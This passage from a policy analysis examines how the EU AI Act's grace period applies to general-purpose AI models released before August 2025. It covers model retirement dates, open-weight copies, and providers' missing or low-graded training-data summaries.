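| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 317 | Amazon Bedrock until 14 October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 303 | Google Cloud until 1 June 2026 |
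| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 486 | Google Cloud until at least 16 October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 486 | Google Cloud, with extended access from October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 July 2025 | None announced | 730 if it stays | Google Cloud listed 20 October 2026 as the end |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 496 | Microsoft Azure sets its own date |
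| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 (oldest version still listed) | 14 January 2027 | 530 | Azure until 31 March or 1 October 2026, depending on the deployment |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 530 | Azure sets its own date |

ChatGPT users lost access to some of these models much earlier than developers did. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 195 days after the cut-off, but left its API unchanged at the time (OpenAI, 2026).

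Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the only model in the table that might still be on its developer's API in August 2027. Google has not announced an end date for it, but that is weak evidence that it will still be available then. On 18 September 2026, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them 45 days later.

The AI Act does not seem to be the reason for these retirements. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. Claude Opus 4 lasted about 13 months on its API, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the cut-off, lasted about 14. If Anthropic had wanted to avoid the 2027 deadline, it would probably have retired Opus 4 unusually early. Google is replacing Gemini 4 Argon, which also came out after the cut-off, two months after its general release in October 2026.

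Cloud providers can keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Amazon offered Claude Sonnet 4 for four months after Anthropic had retired it, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*. AWS promises customers at least 12 months with each model, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Cloud providers can also withdraw a model before its developer does. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled GPT-4o to end on Azure before OpenAI's own retirement date.

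Google's dates are less clear. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer describes a notice from Google that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" on its cloud platform in October 2026, but gives no end date for that access. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another customer asks why Google listed an October end date for Flash-Lite on one platform and none on the other.

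A model's name can keep working after the model has been withdrawn. Since 1 December, Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A business that has not changed its software may therefore be using a different model from the one it tested.

### Does retirement end the duties?

Suppose the Canadian company behind Tern, the invented model from the previous section, switches it off everywhere on 30 June 2027. On the postponement reading, the company's duties for Tern would first apply on 2 August. The company could argue that these duties never apply, because it no longer supplies the model by then.

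Several duties assume that people can still use the model. Article 53 requires providers to give information to businesses that intend to build the model into their products, and no business can do that with Tern after June. A provider must also assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission's Guidelines describe as covering development, market availability and use. If all three have ended, the lifecycle has arguably ended too.

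The opposing argument is that withdrawing a model does not undo the past act of placing it on the market. Article 111(3), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the current text, covers models that "have been placed on the market" before the cut-off. That describes Tern whether or not it is still for sale. The legislators could have limited the clause to models still available in August 2027, but did not.

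EU product law gives this argument some support. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" in line with its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. Under those rules, manufacturers normally have to keep technical documentation for ten years after placing a product on the market, even if they have stopped selling it. The AI Act requires the EU representatives of model providers to keep documentation for the same period.

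The comparison has two weaknesses, though. Writing a document after a product has been withdrawn is a different duty from keeping one that already exists. Customers may also still have a toaster sold in 2024, whereas they have nothing left of a closed model once the provider switches it off.

Whether a duty continues after a company withdraws a model may depend on the duty. The case is strongest for the training-content summary, because a rights holder's interest in whether a company used her work does not end when the company retires the model. The Commission also writes that providers must publish a summary for all their models "placed on the market", with no exception for retired ones. The case is weaker for the technical documentation. Authorities might need it to investigate harm that the model caused while it was available, but they could also request whatever records the company has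 kept.

The case for new risk tests is weak, since tests in 2027 could not improve the safety of a model that nobody uses. Tern's provider could therefore reasonably retire the model instead of running the evaluations planned for April to June. Skipping the summary would be riskier. If the company has the records, it should publish the summary even if it retires the model, or ask the AI Office before August whether it must.

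How models released just after the cut-off are classified still matters once they are retired, because retirement does not undo an earlier breach. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its API on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after releasing it. If the model had its own large pre-training run, the duties applied during that whole year. If it was a later version of Claude Opus 4, which came out before the cut-off, its documentation may never be due.

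OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026. Depending on how OpenAI trained the model, the company will have owed documents for 16 months by then, or it may never owe any.

### When a retired model is not really gone

The argument that a provider has no remaining duties works only if the whole model has left the market. On the Commission's view, a model includes every later version that its provider developed from the same large pre-training run. If one of those versions is still available in August 2027, the provider has to document it, including the original pre-training, so withdrawing only an older version saves very little work.

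OpenAI plans to withdraw gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech-to-text model, on 26 February 2027, six weeks after GPT-4o itself. If OpenAI built it from GPT-4o, as the name suggests, GPT-4o's lifecycle continues until at least then.

Providers may also keep supplying some models privately after withdrawing them from the public. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. If a European customer had such an arrangement for GPT-4.1 in August 2027, OpenAI would still be supplying the model and could hardly argue that its duties had ended. The same applies to a model that the provider still runs internally to deliver a service to others.

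A company can also bring back a withdrawn model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again. It has already arranged for Claude Opus 3 to stay available after its formal retirement. The main obstacle to doing this for every model is cost, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of models the company runs.

If Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 in the EU again in 2028, it would still be a legacy model because Anthropic first supplied it in 2025. But the deadline would have passed, so Anthropic would need complete documents from the day the model returned. A company that keeps old weights for possible reuse should therefore keep the training records too.

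### Open-weight copies

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and in April Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. All three models have open weights, so their developers cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers, even if they stop distributing the models.

Open weights make it much harder to argue that withdrawing a model ends the provider's duties. If Alibaba deleted its Qwen3 downloads in July 2027, European companies could still use the model and pass it on. Since the Commission includes use in a model's lifecycle, Qwen3's lifecycle would continue. The comparison with a toaster also fits open models much better, because customers still have the product after it is withdrawn.

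The developer normally remains responsible for the original model. For example, the Commission treats a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository as the provider. It gives no example of a third party sharing an old copy after the developer has withdrawn the original. The answers below for unmodified copies therefore rely on the Act's definition, which requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed.

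| Who has a copy | Duties under Chapter V |
|---|---|
| The original developer, even after it stops distribution | Probably still responsible for the original model |
| A website that shares an unmodified copy | None |
| A cloud company that runs an unmodified copy for customers | None as a model provider |
| A business that builds the copy into a product | None for the model, though the product may have duties as an AI system |
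| A company that modifies the copy beyond the one-third limit | Responsible for its own change |

Cloud companies can keep an open-weight model commercially available without its developer's involvement. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* lists models from DeepSeek and from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, that Google runs for customers. Those models are recent, but any company with enough computing power could offer R1 in the same way in 2028. Its customers could then have a well-run service but no documentation for the underlying model.

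The developer's obligations depend on the licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, both of which allow anyone to use, modify and share the models. Under the open-source exemption, the two companies should therefore need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, as long as the models pose no systemic risk.

R1 is probably below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek reports that the underlying model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's additional training would have had to roughly triple that total to reach the threshold.

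Llama 4 probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and the Commission names limits based on user numbers as a reason to refuse the exemption. Without the exemption, Meta would have to produce all four documents by August 2027.

Meta probably could not successfully argue that it never placed Llama 4 on the EU market. A developer avoids being the provider only if it clearly rules out EU use, including use inside other companies' products. Meta's terms withhold the licence from individuals and companies based in the EU, but they let people there use products that contain the model.

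### Providers outside the EU or the Code

DeepSeek and Alibaba have the same deadline as European companies because the duties apply wherever a provider is based, but enforcing the duties against them would be harder. The open-source exemption also removes the duty to appoint an EU representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact about R1. The Commission could still fine DeepSeek for a missing summary, but it would have difficulty collecting the money if the company had no assets in the EU.

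Providers that do not sign the Code of Practice have the same deadline and duties as those that do. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Non-signatories can expect extra questions, which may cover changes throughout a model's lifecycle. If the Commission fines a non-signatory, the company cannot cite commitments under the Code as a reason to reduce the fine.

Releasing a model's weights makes the developer's duties harder to escape, but it also means that a recall order from the Commission would achieve little if the model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic could comply with an order to recall a closed Claude model by switching it off everywhere, whereas Alibaba could only remove its own downloads of an open-weight model and ask others to do the same.

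A European business that runs a copy of R1 does not breach Chapter V just because DeepSeek has published no summary. The business can complain to the AI Office, but DeepSeek may never respond. If the business uses the copy in a high-risk product, such as software that sorts CVs, it must meet its own duties from December 2027. Without answers from DeepSeek, it would have to test the copy itself or switch to a model whose provider answers questions.

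## Whether the grace period left a documentation gap

GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released in the first seven months of 2025, and none of them seems to have a training-content summary. The missing summaries do not prove that the grace period made a difference, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also went months without publishing summaries for newer models that the grace period did not cover.

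The grace period caused a documentation gap only where three conditions hold: the Act would have required a document by a given date if Article 111(3) were not in it, the document did not exist on that date, and the provider would probably have produced it if required to. The last condition is the hardest to check because it concerns what providers would have done under a different law. The best evidence is what they did for their newer models.

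The comparison also depends on what the law would have required without Article 111(3). Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models and does not mention release dates, so its duties would most likely have begun on 2 August 2025 for old and new models alike. A court might instead have refused to apply them to models already on sale. In that case, Article 111(3) delayed nothing and is the only reason providers of old models will ever owe these documents. The grace period did more harm under the first reading, which is the more natural one.

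Outsiders can only check whether a company published a training-content summary and whether it voluntarily published a system card. They cannot tell how many of the seven models, if any, have the confidential documents.

### Seven models from early 2025

| Model | Public launch | System card or nearest equivalent | Training-content summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | No system card; a research paper at launch, with safety tests added in September 2025 | None found |
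| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (preview), 17 June 2025 (general release) | Later, about three weeks after the preview | None found |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | At launch, as a model card | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Never | None found |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | At launch | None found |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | At launch | None found |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Later, in a model card dated 20 August 2025 | None found |

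The last column relies on AIAL's list of 80 summaries, which includes none for these models. The researchers had trouble finding summaries, so they could have missed one, but they are unlikely to have missed seven.

The system cards are an uneven substitute. Many businesses built on GPT-4.1, but OpenAI published no card for it, saying it was not a frontier model. Even the long cards mostly cover safety tests and contain little about training data. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed broad types of data, such as public web pages up to March 2025, material from third parties, data from users who had opted in, and synthetic data, but did not name websites or datasets.

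On one point, the amount of training data, Meta's voluntary document was more precise than the Commission's mandatory template would have required. Meta wrote that it had trained the two Llama 4 models on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens, including public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In the template, it would only have had to tick "more than 10 trillion".

Reliable usage figures for individual models are rare. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though this counts downloads, not users. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure excludes API use, where businesses tend to keep older models longer.

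Some providers did not use the extra time. SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face, came out on 8 July 2025 and is therefore a legacy model. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *SmolLM3-3B* (2026), its training-data summary dates from 25 July 2025, one day after the Commission published the template and eight days before the duties began for any provider. Hugging Face had an easy case, however, because it trained the model only on public datasets, without user data or commercial licences.

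Microsoft has summarised even older models. AIAL's list includes summaries for about a dozen Microsoft models from before the cut-off, including Phi-1 from 2023, which is probably too small to count as a general-purpose model. So developers can summarise an old model's training data well before August 2027, at least if the model is small. Writing a good summary may be harder, since the one for Phi-4 has the only F in AIAL's table.

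### What happened with newer models

The comparison with newer models depends heavily on the AI Accountability Lab's work. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the Commission's template into 242 checks, including 46 on data the provider collected from the web and 14 on user data. The transparency grade is based on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade, which reflects whether someone could act on the information, is based on accessibility and comprehension.

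A vague summary can still score well on some criteria. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic's summary 100% for consistency but 40% for completeness. The summary's overall grades were C for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

The grades are the researchers' judgement, not a legal finding. Nobody outside a company can check whether it described its data truthfully. But the counts are informative even to readers who disagree with the grades.

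| Date of the count | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The January search was meant to be exhaustive. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that four providers had published summaries, all with small or open-source models. At least one of the five summaries, the one for SmolLM3, was for a legacy model that did not need it yet. OpenAI and Google had released major models after the cut-off and published no summaries for them. If the grace period had been the main obstacle, the newer models should have had summaries and the legacy models should have lacked them.

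The number then rose almost eightfold in under seven months. Version 1 of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, which was 231 days after the model entered the EU market and three days before the Commission could impose fines. Its summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, 97 days after that model's release.

The order of the dates suggests that preparation time does not explain OpenAI's delay. If it did, the summary for GPT-5.2 should have been ready months before the one for GPT-5.5, which came out more than four months later, but it is dated one day after it. OpenAI seems to have worked towards the start of enforcement rather than the release of either model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 ten days before enforcement began, and the model's summary is dated one day after its release.

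In December 2025, Open Future suggested that providers were buying time and playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for someone else to publish the first complete training data summary. It pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code of Practice but had published no more than a short passage each about the data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that companies were presumably exploiting a "legal gray area". That is a little generous, because the duty to publish a summary clearly applied to genuinely new models, even though there was no penalty for breaching it.

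There are thus three different reasons why a document might be missing, and they have different legal consequences:

| Missing summary | Most likely reason | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, at any time so far | Grace period | Probably not |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 to July 2026 | Year without enforcement | Yes, though the Commission could not yet impose a fine |
| A separately trained model from 2026 that still has no summary | Non-compliance | Yes |
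| Claude Opus 4.1 | Grace period or non-compliance, depending on how Anthropic trained it | Unclear |

The last row is not an isolated case. AIAL lists six Claude models as lacking a summary, starting with Opus 4.1 and ending with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All of them came out between August 2025 and February 2026. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the lab has found summaries for Anthropic's main models. Anthropic may regard the six as later versions of legacy models, or it may have decided to start with models released closer to the enforcement date. An outsider sees the same thing in both cases. (GPT-5, whose status is also disputed, raises the same problem.)

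At least one of the 46 listed models, Palmyra X5, is probably there by mistake. The company Writer launched it in April 2025, so its summary is not due until 2027. But most of the models came out after the cut-off, and their providers probably cannot all claim the extra time.

In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard collected summaries for eleven models before enforcement began and attributed most of the absences to the 2027 deadline rather than defiance. But one of his examples, Anthropic's Fable 5, is a 2026 model, so the grace period doesn't cover it. Anthropic has since published a summary for it, a year before summaries for legacy models are due, which suggests that the relevant deadline was August 2026.

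The Commission also appears to regard some of the absences as possible breaches. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in August 2026 that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

### How much of the delay the grace period explains

If the duties had applied to old and new models alike from August 2025, companies would have had to publish summaries for all seven models straight away. But a company that left GPT-5.2 without a summary until the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began, would probably have published one for GPT-4.1 at about the same time.

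On that assumption, the grace period made no practical difference in its first year. Its effect began on 2 August 2026 and, for a closed model, lasts until the developer withdraws the model. The table below uses the API dates already given for four of the closed models and treats the open-weight models as available throughout.

| Model | Days available after 2 August 2025 | Of these, days after 2 August 2026 |
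|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 317 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 486 | 121 |
| o3 | 496 | 131 |
| GPT-4.1 | 530 | 165 |
| Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | 730 | 365 |

The middle column shows the gap measured against the law, and the right-hand column shows it measured against how companies behave. The right-hand figure is zero for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic retired the model seven weeks before enforcement started, and about five and a half months for GPT-4.1.

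Even these shorter periods may overstate the grace period's effect. On 7 August 2026, AIAL had found 39 summaries and counted another 20 as missing, so about a third of the summaries it looked for did not seem to exist, even though their providers had no grace period. Without the grace period, some legacy models would presumably still have had no summary, and DeepSeek's are likely examples. In early August, AIAL could find only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and DeepSeek's summary for its V4 model appeared on AIAL's list only later.

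However, API dates understate the grace period's effect in one respect. A summary published in August 2026 would have stayed useful after the model's withdrawal, particularly to people whose work is in the training data. If a company never has to document a retired model, the grace period has prevented the summary rather than delayed it by five months.

### Who went without information

A newspaper publisher who wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on her articles has the clearest complaint. According to the European Commission, the summary should help rights holders assess what kinds of content a company used and how far it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. If OpenAI had filled in the template properly, the publisher could have looked for her newspaper's domain in the list of the most used sites.

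But the summaries that companies have published for newer models would not have let her do this. AIAL found in August 2026 that no provider had named the specific websites it had crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that a non-profit releases at regular intervals, but did not give the version they had used, so nobody can look up whether a particular article was in it. Some providers did not even name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

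The publisher is therefore missing a great deal of information that the law requires, but OpenAI would probably have given her little of it anyway. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's summary for that model a D+ for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI wrote in general terms where the template encourages detail. Of the 64 summaries the lab has graded so far, 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

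The template is partly responsible for the gap. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticized the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of the exact figures on size and composition that the think tank had proposed. A company could fill in every field honestly and still leave many questions open.

Training-data summaries have readers besides rights holders. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* mentions data-protection advocates, who want to know how companies remove personal information, and start-ups looking for good sources of data to license. Anti-discrimination groups may want to know whose language and experiences a model learned from. A summary of a widely used older model could be useful to these readers even without a list of websites, since it would at least have to cover languages, user data and synthetic data.

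California law has filled a little of the gap by requiring developers to describe the training data of generative AI systems released since 2022, which includes the period when most legacy models came out. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company started collecting data in about 2018 and first used it in 2021, and that the data may include copyrighted works. But OpenAI wrote one text for all its systems, so the summary doesn't show how the data for GPT-4.1 differed from the data for o3.

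It is harder to say how much information businesses that build on a legacy model lack. They already get a lot of practical information, because a provider that wants customers has to explain how to call its model, which inputs it accepts and what it costs. Where there is a system card, they can also read about known weaknesses. During the grace period, however, they have no right to demand the rest, such as where the training data came from and how the provider prepared it.

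OpenAI invites EU customers to request model documentation through a form, but it is not publicly known whether it sends them anything for GPT-4.1. Mätzler mentions the AI Office's new reporting channel for companies that build on models. A business that receives an unhelpful answer can use it, but for a legacy model there is probably no infringement to report yet. The documentation gap does limited harm for now because the deadline for high-risk products is December 2027. It does more harm to a company that has to choose a model today and wants to know which provider will be able to answer its questions by then.

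The authorities have lost the least from the grace period. Until August 2026 they would have seen a complete file on o3 only if OpenAI had volunteered it, and since then the Commission has had the power to test systemic-risk models itself.

### Older models in the records of newer ones

A missing summary for an old model can also leave the record of a new one incomplete, because developers increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by older models. OpenAI names "GPT-5, o-series models, and GPT-4 family models" as sources of such data for GPT-5.2.

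Suppose GPT-4.1 was trained on a specialist website about a medical condition, and OpenAI then used it to generate thousands of practice questions and answers for GPT-5.2. Some of the website's content may have reached GPT-5.2 that way. Readers of the GPT-5.2 summary would learn that older models generated some of the data, but not what those models were trained on. They would need a summary for GPT-4.1 to find out, and none exists.

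GPT-5.4 wrote some of GPT-5.5's training data. If the GPT-5.2 summary also covers GPT-5.4, a reader can trace the chain of models further back, to the GPT-4 family and the o-series. The chain ends there, because those models have a 2027 deadline, and OpenAI will have withdrawn most of them by then.

The grace period is only partly responsible for this. "GPT-4 family" is a group of models that OpenAI released over about two years, so even a full set of summaries for them would not show which one generated the data. OpenAI also used specialised internal and outside models that it does not name. It could have described the origins of the synthetic data in the optional comments box, but entered "N/A". The AI Accountability Lab notes that Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 does not name any of the models behind its synthetic data.

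A related gap appears when one company modifies another's model. Microsoft trained DeepSeek-R1 further and released the result in April 2025 as MAI-DS-R1. AIAL has found a summary for Microsoft's version but none for the original. A company that modifies a model only needs to summarize the data it added, so a reader of Microsoft's summary could still know nothing about the much larger part of the training that came before.

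Nobody outside the companies can say how much this matters because, as Maynard points out, providers have to state in the template whether they used a type of data but not how much of it. Synthetic data could be a tiny part of what GPT-5.2 learned from or a large one. Much of the same original material also probably reached GPT-5.2 directly, since OpenAI crawled the web for it from about 2018. The missing summaries matter most for sources that OpenAI used for an older model and later dropped, for example because a website had opted out. The new model's summary could then correctly omit the site, even though its content had indirectly influenced the model.

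### Was the extra time justified?

Defenders of the grace period can argue that developers had already documented their models in system cards, which told the public a good deal about how o3 and Claude Opus 4 behaved in safety tests. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* lists system cards and model documentation among the resources it offers to customers preparing for the Act. The argument is fair for safety, at least for those two models, but much weaker for copyright, which most cards cover in a sentence or a short paragraph. It also depends on companies choosing to publish, and OpenAI chose not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1.

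A better argument is that old records are hard to reconstruct. A developer that mixed licensed archives, user conversations and several years of web crawling in 2022 would find its training data much harder to document than Hugging Face did with SmolLM3. Microsoft received a poor grade for its early summary of Phi-4, an older model, but its grade for a 2026 Phi model is hardly better, so age may not be the reason.

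But this argument has weakened for companies that keep releasing models. Once OpenAI had traced its old crawls for GPT-5.2, it could presumably have produced a similar summary for GPT-4.1 with much less work, though it would still have had to find out which data went into which model.

Because companies replace their models quickly, it makes more sense to document a model early or not at all than to set a deadline two years later. If hardly anyone will use GPT-4.1 in 2027, its provider's engineers may do more good by documenting the models that people will use. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o in ChatGPT supports this. But the two-year grace period is longer than the remaining life of nearly every closed model it covers. People used these models heavily in 2025 without a right to a summary, and by the time they have that right, there may be nobody left who needs the product.

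The last defence is that retroactive duties are unfair. A company that trained a model in 2022 could not have known which records the EU would require, and the Commission published the template only nine days before the duties began. This argument is convincing for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, but less so for the seven models in the first table, which all came out after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Their developers knew before launch that a summary would eventually be due, though they did not yet know its format. California's law also shows that a legislature can require a description of older training data without a long transition, though it requires far less detail. Describing past conduct is also a lighter burden than changing it, and the Commission does not require companies to change it.

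The legislators could have given providers one year for the training-content summary and two for everything else. Technical documentation and risk assessments for old models take months of work, and few people outside the AI Office would benefit from having them a year earlier. The summary is shorter, and the Commission already allows providers of legacy models to declare gaps in it. With a one-year deadline, the summaries would have been due on the day enforcement began. Judging by GPT-5.2, many companies would have met that date, but the AI Accountability Lab would have graded their summaries D+.

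Open Future suspects that all the major developers train on more or less the same material, everything they can get from the public web, and that complete summaries would list nearly identical websites. If so, the dispute could matter less, because a publisher could learn most of what she wanted to know about the old models from a good summary for one new model. But no large developer has published such a list for any model, new or old, so the theory remains untested.
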